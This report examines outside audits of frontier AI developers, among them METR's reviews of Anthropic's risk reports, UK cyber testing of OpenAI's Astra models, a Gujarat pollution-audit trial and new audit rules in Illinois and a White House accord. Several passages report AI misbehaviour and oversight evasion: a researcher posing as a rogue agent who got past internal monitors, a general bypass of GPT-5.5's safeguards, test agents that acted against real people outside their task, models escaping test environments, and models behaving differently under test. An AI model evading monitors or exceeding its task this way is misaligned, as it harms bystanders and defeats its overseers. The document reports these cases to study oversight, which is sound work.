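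METR repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6 in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). On 11 February 2026, a small team received Anthropic's report, including five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. The team also saw a draft of Anthropic's internal critique and asked more than two dozen questions. METR sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later, Anthropic revised its report, and METR submitted its final review on 4 March.

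METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It had two main objections to the argument. Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial scenarios to see whether the model would misbehave, and METR expected the model to recognise them as artificial. Anthropic also had little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do without help, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

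Anthropic's revisions led METR to withdraw two significant objections and six minor ones. For example, METR had objected that Anthropic's central argument dealt mainly with bad goals arising from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, although such goals could also arise earlier in training. The review improved the document, but it is less clear whether it made the model safer. METR recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all of its internal use of the coding tool Claude Code, up from 10 percent, which would have changed the company's practice.

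METR softened or dropped other objections because of information Anthropic gave it privately. For example, Anthropic told METR that its automated scan for training tasks that rewarded a model for seeking power had failed on 4 percent of the tasks. Anthropic said its staff had done a basic check of those unscanned tasks and found them no more worrying than the others, which reassured METR considerably. METR deserves credit for publishing this, but it was relying on Anthropic's account of the check, as an auditor at AAL-1 generally must.

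Anthropic's first full Risk Report, also from February, argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed this part of the report from 6 March to 27 April. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is much more critical, mostly because Anthropic's case relied on the same survey of 16 people.

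Survey participants judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of them thought it could. But the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so participants could all have chosen it while putting the chance at 40 percent. Five participants had given higher answers at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

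In its March review, METR accepted that all five had changed their answers, though it worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them. During the later review, Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and METR had repeated the mistake. The error did not matter much to the overall risk. But correcting a basic fact about 16 people took a second review with more detail about the follow-up, and a reviewer working from documents would miss many errors like it.

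METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own tests, and because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. If METR had reviewed the same report before the release, it would have had no record of public use to rely on, and might well have had to say that Anthropic had not made its case.

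METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey, so it wrote one review of the report as it stood and another of the corrected version. METR (2026) recommends the original review. Publishing both was sensible, because otherwise a company could fix the problems a reviewer found and leave readers thinking there had never been any.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews but did not use it. The only redaction reworded one minor point that revealed too much about how Anthropic trained Opus 4.6. METR says the veto was part of a pilot and that it wants to limit companies to redactions in future reviews. METR does not say in either review who paid for the work, although Brundage and colleagues think auditors should have to disclose their financial relationships.

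### Deeper access, at more companies

*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader pilot that METR also ran, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would escape their developers' control. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

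As part of its work with Anthropic, METR sent a researcher to spend weeks inside the company with access to internal systems. The researcher acted as a misbehaving AI agent and tried to get past the software that monitors agents. METR (2026) reports that the researcher succeeded with only modest effort. But monitoring the researcher's notes and brainstorming as well would have exposed the attempt almost immediately, so METR thinks current models would find it very hard to get past the monitors.

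Reading Anthropic's description of its monitors would not have revealed this. The exercise goes some way towards AAL-2, because METR examined a safeguard directly and looked at how companies use AI internally. But AAL-3 requires the authority to examine anything, and METR was far from having that.

### When Anthropic has to invite a reviewer

Anthropic's policy rarely requires it to seek such reviews. Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The "highly capable" standard is demanding, and it also applies to Anthropic's promises to delay.

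In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, a more powerful model than Opus 4.6, Anthropic described the model as well below the level of its human engineers. The capability condition was therefore probably still not close to being met in mid-2026, and METR's reviews that spring went beyond what the policy would have required.

Since April 2026, Anthropic has also had to arrange a review whenever its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The trust is a separate body that elects a majority of Anthropic's board. Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, but the trust has to approve them. They must have experience with tests of dangerous capabilities and no financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. Anthropic also rules out teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on continued work with AI companies like itself.

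Reviewers under this policy would have a stronger right to publish than METR had. Apart from confidential information, they could publish what they liked, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. The timing is less favourable, because Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy first approve a report and then pass it to the board and the trust. Reviewers get it within a week of that and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier, but for now reviewers would mostly comment on decisions that management had already made.

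Anthropic also promises to have an outsider check, about once a year, whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The outsider will not assess whether the results were good.

The present arrangement can miss failures like the one Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. The security blog ai.rud.is reports in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The gap affected protection against known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic revised its earlier risk assessment for the worse. METR had not reviewed the sections on these weapons in the February report. Even if it had, it might not have found the gap, because someone reviewing an argument tends to assume that the filters it describes are running. An auditor reading the logs would have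 been much more likely to find it.

Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust did not ask for an external review of the August report either. He thought it should at least ask for one next time.

### The UK tests of OpenAI's Astra models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) mainly tests models. It is part of a government department, so it does not depend on developers' fees. On 1 December 2026 it published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which gives results for those two OpenAI models and the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

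AISI had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Each model tried to compromise the network without human help. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so AISI had access that ordinary customers do not get. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. No model had completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small and weakly defended network until April.

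There are good reasons not to read this as a forecast of real attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that an error in the setup gave the model a head start. AISI also says the results do not apply to the public versions with their safeguards on. But GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the quickest in under five and a half hours, so luck can't explain the result. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments in response.

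The test mostly confirmed what OpenAI had already disclosed. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it later gave the model that rating. AISI says its results support the rating. The results are useful because they show that OpenAI was not understating the danger, but they gave the company no obvious reason to change anything. The test does not show whether the safeguards on the public version work.

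AISI had less success answering that question for an earlier model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that AISI's experts needed six hours to find a general way around the safeguards on GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside testers it had hired confirmed this, but AISI could not properly test the final version. The outside test led OpenAI to change a safeguard, as one would hope, but the public has to take OpenAI's word that the change was enough.

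This kind of testing carries its own risks. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident the institute had reported in August. AISI had given AI agents internet access for a cyber evaluation, and in a few runs they took action against real people outside their task. AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs evaluations. By October it had resumed most of its work. Developers now have a reasonable safety argument for being selective about who gets a model without safeguards, but a less scrupulous developer could use the same argument as an excuse.

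### Does goodwill make reviewers timid?

METR could write its reviews only because Anthropic agreed to share the documents. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, which can create a conflict of interest. A reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. The company also decides what the reviewer sees and when.

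METR seems to have been a candid reviewer. It said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that Anthropic's summary of a survey was inaccurate, even though Anthropic held a veto. Anthropic presumably benefited from allowing this criticism, since a company gains very little from inviting a review that can only be favorable.

The veto is still a serious weakness. In the payoff example at the start, honesty was the better choice only if the chance of exposure was above one half. Suppose a reviewer would catch a false claim 80 percent of the time, but the company vetoes half of the damaging reviews. The chance of exposure is then only 40 percent, and lying becomes the better choice again. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was conducting a review. If no review had appeared, attentive readers would have suspected that it was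 damaging, much as attentive buyers become suspicious when a developer stays silent. That gives a company a reason not to use its veto, but it does much less to prevent a reviewer from softening criticism without being asked.

The best argument for invited reviews is that without them hardly anyone would be able to do a compulsory one. Anthropic notes that there are no established organisations or procedures for reviewing reports like its own. METR worked out much of its method while doing these reviews, reusing the criteria it had developed in 2025 for judging redactions. AISI also learned from its own mistakes. Within months of METR's first review of a sabotage report, four large companies had joined its pilot. That looks a little like a race to the top, although METR organised the pilot and nobody has shown that the companies joined because of one another.

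Outside reviews began by invitation, but continuing to rely on invitations alone is harder to justify. A company with something to hide can decline to take part, and xAI, which had already dropped its commitment to outside testing of its safeguards, was not among the four companies in METR's pilot. Invited reviewers also tend to arrive after the release and examine the parts of the company's case that it offers them. Illinois law now requires audits, and developers have pledged others in an accord with the White House. These audits could reach companies that would never have asked for one.

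It is hard to tell from these cases how much goodwill affects what reviewers write. METR's criticism might have been harsher if Anthropic had no say over METR's access, but there is no uninvited review of the same reports for comparison. Researchers made that kind of comparison for pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat by changing who chose and paid them.

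## An experiment on who pays the auditor: pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, in western India, ordered some of the state's most polluting factories to have an outsider audit them every year. Farmers had sued the state for letting industry dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board had too few staff to inspect every plant. An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

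Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The court saw that this could cause problems and added some safeguards. For example, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

By 2009, regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) puts the average audit fee at about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At that fee, an auditor who took every sample would have lost about 16,000 rupees, so many auditors presumably skipped samples and made up the readings. The board's reviews of the reports were mostly a formality.

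### What the researchers changed

The board agreed to let the researchers test a different system. They took all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, and randomly placed 233 under new rules for two years. The other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
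- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, whatever they reported.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, for the same pollutants at the same places. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat measurements got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

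The repeat measurements also showed the researchers how much plants really polluted. Towards the end of the trial, they sent the same colleges to a sample of plants under the old system, where the auditors had no reason to expect a check. About six months after the last audit, they measured pollution at plants in both groups, so their estimate of how much plants cleaned up doesn't rely on the auditors' reports.

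### More honest reports and cleaner water

Under the old system, auditors tended to report that plants were just inside the legal limit. They reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59 percent were over it in the repeat measurements. The table gives the share of particle readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, a range in which a made-up reading would look acceptable without looking too good.

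| | Auditors' readings | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old system | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. They did not end false reporting, since auditors still reported far too many readings just under the limit.

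Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. The reform therefore didn't work just by attracting more honest firms, which is a reason to be wary of relying on an auditor's good character.

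Pollution fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28 percent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. The change in air pollution and the rise of less than 3 percentage points in the share of readings within the limit were both too small to distinguish from chance.

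The improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, probably because an honest report put them at much greater risk of punishment than plants slightly over the limit. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70 percent when a plant exceeded it more than tenfold.

The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on honesty. The pollution estimate depends partly on extremely high readings from several plants under the old system, and limiting the influence of the top 1 percent of readings cuts it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the high readings are genuine, because those plants had a record of breaking the rules. They also estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though they call these numbers far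 from definitive.

### Which change made the difference?

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all four. Testing each change separately would have required many more plants.

The evidence on bonuses for accuracy is weaker. They began only in the second year, when the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else could have changed at the start of that year, but the timing suggests that the bonuses helped.

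The higher fee probably had little effect by itself. Taking the samples properly cost auditors about 26,000 rupees more than skipping them, but the average fee rose by only 21,000. An auditor could have made more money by accepting the new fee and continuing to invent readings. The repeat measurements and the risk of losing future work are the most likely reasons that auditors didn't.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. If the fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling, a randomly assigned auditor still has to skimp on it. If plants can choose their auditors, repeat measurements help less, because auditors still gain from a reputation for leniency. Without repeat measurements, an auditor can keep the higher fee or share it with the plant in return for future favours. The trial did not show this, but the argument is a good reason not to adopt only the cheapest parts.

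### What Gujarat kept

Gujarat adopted only some parts of the experiment's design. The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat measurements in 2012, but they also needed the High Court's approval, and the reform did not start until January 2015. Since then, software has assigned the auditors, so neither plants nor officials can choose them. The board was still assigning auditors at random in 2020, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

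In 2019, 3ie reported that officials were still checking the audit reports instead of sending anyone to the plants to repeat the measurements. Officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have been to blame.

India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG) later examined 26 of the new audit reports in a 2022 chapter, *Other important issues*. Some of the auditors' air readings did not match the board's own inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. The auditors calculated a plant's total pollution in only six of the reports, and five of those calculations were wrong. The CAG also complained that the public could not see the reports, and concluded that the scheme's purpose had been defeated.

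This doesn't prove that auditors had gone back to inventing readings, because honest measurements on different days can differ. The 26 reports also covered plants such as power stations and refineries, unlike the smaller textile factories in the trial. But repeat measurements would have helped the board find out why the numbers disagreed. The state had abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts in 2018, which probably made checking harder.

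Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the reform but did not adopt it. The national government has since taken up part of it. Rules that the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025 call for random assignment and leave the fees to later guidelines. They also let auditors take on audits assigned by a plant's owner, which could bring back the old problem. The ministry did not put the National Productivity Council in charge of the scheme until March 2026, according to the council's page *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*, and in late May the council was still saying that application forms for auditors would be available soon.

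### Shopping for a lenient rater

Credit ratings have the same conflict of interest. A company that borrows by selling bonds pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay. Investors want the rating to be accurate, but the company wants it to be high, because a high rating lowers the interest it must pay.

Suppose a company's true chance of default is 5 percent, and three honest rating agencies estimate it at 4, 5 and 6 percent. If the company can learn their estimates before it hires one, it will hire the first, and investors will see an estimate of 4 percent. The published rating is too favourable, although nobody has lied. The other two agencies also learn that caution loses them business, and may be less cautious next time. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a complaint that parts of the market punish quality in this way,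 because the work goes to the agency that demands the least financial protection in return for its top rating.

If so, adding more agencies could make ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn tested this on American corporate bonds in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011). Moody's and Standard & Poor's had long dominated the market when a third agency, Fitch, began to grow. Fitch's share of ratings in the typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. This let them compare how the older agencies' ratings changed in industries where Fitch gained a lot of business and in industries where it gained little.

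As Fitch's share rose, the older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded. The ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. Companies that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

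Becker and Milbourn found that companies' accounts predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, which counts against the explanation that defaults there were harder to predict anyway. They suggest that either shopping or a weaker concern for reputation could explain the results. An agency that expects less future business has less reason to protect its good name. Simple shopping fits these bonds rather poorly, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated almost every bond that Fitch did, so companies seldom chose one agency instead of another.

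The finding is also disputed. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), Bae, Kang and Wang re-examined Fitch's growth and found no link between its market share and the level of ratings once they accounted for unobserved differences between industries. The evidence that competition corrupts raters is therefore weaker than the evidence from Gujarat, where the researchers could randomise. Still, neither case gives much reason to expect that having more AI auditors would make audits more honest if developers still chose their own. Under the old system, Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, which competed on price and leniency.

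### From factories to AI developers

An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant in the same way. Some claims about AI safety allow a similar check. A second team can rerun an automated hacking test on the same version of a model, or read a random sample of logs to see whether a filter was on. METR made an accidental check of this kind when it looked again at Anthropic's staff survey and found a missing answer.

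But nobody can measure whether the risk of sabotage is "very low". If two reviewers disagree, there may be no way to tell which is wrong, and a bonus for accuracy would reward reviewers for agreeing with whoever checks them. Even a repeated test can mislead if the second team is less skilled. Paying for accuracy therefore suits only the factual parts of an AI audit. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends making audit goals as precise as possible, which would let a second team check a larger share of the work.

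Unannounced checks should transfer better to AI. Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters that day and turn them off afterwards. An AI developer could prepare an unusually cautious version of a model for its evaluators, and the model itself may behave differently when it detects a test. Records of ordinary use that an auditor picks without warning are harder to prepare.

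There are too few frontier developers to repeat the trial with them. With five or ten companies, researchers could not separate the effect of new audit rules from other differences between the companies. But a public body can take the choice of auditor away from developers even when there are only a few. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) argues for a regulator or accreditation body to choose AI auditors, or for a central fund to pay them, with an oversight board to set standards and discipline auditors who break them. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* proposes that auditors the developer did not select get access to a model before its full release.

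Reassigning auditors every year would probably be a mistake, though. A textile plant takes a few days to audit, whereas METR's researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic to test one set of safeguards. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when an auditor has to invest in learning about the client. A fixed term of, say, three years would preserve most of the benefit as long as the developer couldn't end it early or extend it.

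A shortage of auditors is a harder problem. More audit firms wanted to work under Gujarat's new rules than the researchers needed, so a dishonest one would have been easy to replace. A regulator with only two or three qualified AI auditors can't easily dismiss one. Public appointment could also make the shortage worse. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) warns that public appointment adds bureaucracy and delay, and that private auditors may need security clearances and still get less access than a public body would.

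The shortage also makes it hard for auditors to avoid depending on any one client. Brundage and colleagues discuss limiting any single client to 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's revenue, but suggest that a higher limit may be necessary because there are so few frontier developers. An auditor with five equal clients gets 20 percent of its revenue from each, and would need ten to meet the stricter limit.

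A central pool would address this dependence more directly, because no developer would control the auditor's income. But the auditor would then depend on whoever ran the pool. A government running it might not welcome bad news either if it were eager for its own country's companies to win, so the pool's managers should probably not be able to cut an auditor's fee because of the auditor's findings.

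Developers can also influence auditors in ways other than choosing and paying them. Brundage and colleagues note that many AI experts own shares in frontier companies. They recommend public registers of such conflicts, waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit, and restrictions on selling other services to a client. The Gujarat trial didn't test any of these measures. They seem sensible, but auditors lied under Gujarat's old system even though its written rules also included sensible safeguards.

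The trial also provides little evidence about access and publication. An AI developer that could not choose its auditor could still withhold documents or, as Anthropic could with METR, veto the report. In Gujarat, a plant that submitted no audit risked closure, and the board could act on a bad report even if the public never saw it. Better auditing reduced pollution mainly at plants that had good reason to fear the board would use this power. An honest AI audit might change very little if it led to no penalty and customers and investors never saw it.

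## Audits by law and by pledge: Illinois and the White House accord

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Less than three months later, six companies promised at the White House to hire outside auditors too. The companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire an auditor, and the Illinois audits start in 2028, so for now the evidence covers the design of the two schemes, not their results.

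### What Illinois requires

Much of Illinois's SB 315 repeats California's SB 53. Both laws apply to the same companies, define catastrophic risk the same way, and require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify the annual audit as the significant step beyond the California and New York laws.

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an official version from before the governor signed it, requires a large developer to retain a third party each year to audit its compliance with the part of the act on frameworks and publication. The auditor must determine whether the company published a framework on all the required subjects, whether it followed that framework, whether its transparency reports were complete, and whether it made false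 or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The audit need not cover incident reporting or the treatment of whistleblowers, which are in other parts of the act.

Outsiders have hardly ever carried out this compliance check. Suppose a company's framework says that filters against questions about weapons run on every public version of its models. The auditor could ask for the logs and find a gap like the eleven-month one that Anthropic missed. The audit report would then have to describe the gap, explain how it happened and recommend improvements. But the company still writes the rules, as in California. If its framework said only that it uses filters where appropriate, the auditor might find the same gap and have no violation to report.

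The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the act. It can set security rules that require auditors to read documents on its premises, forbid them to take copies, and restrict their notes. The act does not mention interviews with staff or tests of the models themselves. An auditor could argue that interviews are necessary, but a reluctant company could respond that they are not "materials."

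The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models.

These rules prevent the crudest forms of corruption, such as a bonus for a clean report, but not the kind researchers found in Gujarat, where factories chose their own pollution auditors and auditors gained from a reputation for leniency. An Illinois developer can replace a strict auditor with a milder one the following year without offering a conditional payment. The act sets no minimum term for an auditor, does not limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, and does not require anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's work.

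Illinois could have avoided some of this fairly easily by picking the auditors itself and paying them with fees from developers. The state will already require large developers, from 2027, to register with its emergency management agency every year and pay a share of the cost of administering the act.

### What the public and the state will see

The act's publication rules are stronger. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. In the report, the auditor must state whether the company "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls, explain the audit methods, and list the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they had. The lead auditor must sign the report.

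When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, Anthropic could veto publication. Auditors have stronger rights under the Illinois law, because a developer has no such veto and so cannot simply suppress a damaging audit.

A developer could still hide part of a report through redactions. The permitted grounds are much the same as in California, and the developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why. Officials who ask for the report are entitled only to the redacted version. The attorney general could presumably demand more during a lawsuit, but OpenAI answered subpoenas from California's attorney general partly with redacted messages.

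If the audit shows that a company violated its framework, only the attorney general can sue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Skipping the audit carries the same penalties. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit giving moderate assurance costs $1 million or more, so the first fine for skipping an audit could be less than the price of one that gives that assurance. The large companies will probably comply anyway, because refusing an audit would look terrible, but the fine gives them little reason to buy more than the cheapest audit that satisfies the law.

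The act provides no penalty for an auditor who writes a false report, and it does not let the state stop a release because of a bad report.

The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and have it audited begin a year later. A developer that becomes large enough after that gets 90 days before it has to hire an auditor. The act sets no date for finishing an audit, and an auditor who starts in January 2028 will have almost no record of compliance to examine. So the first informative reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029, when the models they describe will be old.

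### Who may call themselves an auditor

Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have such standards, but Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet exists for what a rigorous audit of frontier AI involves. Until someone writes one, the auditor and the client will largely decide between themselves what counts as rigorous.

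California has started with rules for auditors. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws about them, neither of which requires any developer to hire one. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains how the laws fit together. SB 813 asks the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups to write standards and procedures for "independent verification organizations", the companies or non-profits that would do the audits. AB 1405 creates a public registry and forbids anyone not on it to offer or conduct an AI audit.

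Illinois will require audits but will not license auditors. A developer could hire an auditor registered in California, which will register auditors without requiring frontier audits, to do its Illinois audit. The benefit would depend on the standards, which the working groups have yet to write. If anyone could register by filling in a form, the registry would mainly be a public list of auditors.

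California may go further. Johnson (2026) reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that Newsom asked a group of experts whether evaluators should work inside the most advanced companies and whether the state should define an adequate audit. He wanted their recommendations in November.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license independent AI auditors and to recommend a bill. According to the Transparency Coalition, legislators should be considering a bill in early 2027. Licensing would give a state more power than registration usually does, because the state could refuse a licence to an incompetent auditor or withdraw it from a dishonest one. That power would partly provide a penalty for auditors, which Illinois lacks.

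The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has also published its own minimum conditions for independent evaluations, called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, thinks they have many loopholes. The employment check does not cover people who recently left the company under evaluation, used to consult for it, or have a job offer from it. Evaluators must disclose that a competitor owns part of their organisation, but the rules do not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling it. An evaluator's donors can hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them.

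Bak-Coleman is a harsh critic who considers these evaluators already captured, but the loopholes he describes matter for Illinois too. An auditor who hopes to join the company next year has no ordinary financial interest in it yet, but may have a stronger reason to please it than someone who owns a few shares. Illinois does require the report to list conflicts of interest, though the auditor decides what counts as one.

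### What six companies promised at the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four commitments:

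- The company has internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It should also ensure that they do not hack into or otherwise enter systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
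- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

Banks and other large companies often layer their controls this way. The layers would fill some of the governance gap that Stelling and colleagues found in the AI companies' voluntary frameworks. The sentence about hacking is newer. Over the summer, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that models had got out of their test environments, most seriously in the attack on Hugging Face.

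The accord created no legal duties. But it said that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote him as expecting the companies to end up "policing each other".

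That expectation is close to the theory of a race to the top, but the accord gives the companies little information for policing each other. The auditor's findings go to a committee of the audited company's board, and none of the four commitments requires the company to publish them or show them to rivals or the government. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and they might exchange findings at those meetings. A customer choosing between two signatories would still know only that both had promised an audit.

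The board committee could still do some good, much as certifying safety records may have made mine managers pay attention to them. Directors may find it hard to ignore a bad report about their own company's controls, particularly if they might later have to explain in court why they ignored it.

### The deadlines, and who has the contracts

The accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

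| By the end of | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and announce when and how it will introduce technical controls |
| January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

Somewhat oddly, a company is supposed to hire its auditor a month before it has to have the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably check. If the company hires at the deadline, the board committee meets at most a few weeks into the audit. Brundage and colleagues think even a limited audit takes weeks to a few months, so most committees will probably hold their first meeting without any substantial findings. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

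The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, names no auditor that any of the six has hired. It quotes the White House as saying that the auditor will "monitor model safety". That could mean testing models, which requires different expertise from assessing whether a company's controls work. A specialist in cyberattacks, for example, might test models well without knowing how to assess controls.

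Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how an auditor should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is now judging, and ask it to examine only a narrow list of things. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the four commitments do leave these points undefined.

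The table compares the two schemes as they stand:

| | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Six signatories |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | The developer | The developer |
| What the auditor assesses | Compliance with the company's framework and the act's publication rules | Whether the company's controls work |
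| Who sees the findings | The public and the state, with redactions | A committee of the company's board |
| Penalty for having no audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | None |
| Start | Audits from 2028 | Auditor hired by the end of 2026 |

The accord's audits start a year earlier than those in Illinois and check something more useful, whether controls work, since controls can fail even when a company fully follows its framework. The accord also includes xAI, which was not part of METR's pilot. But it is far weaker on publication and enforcement.

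### Proposals in Congress

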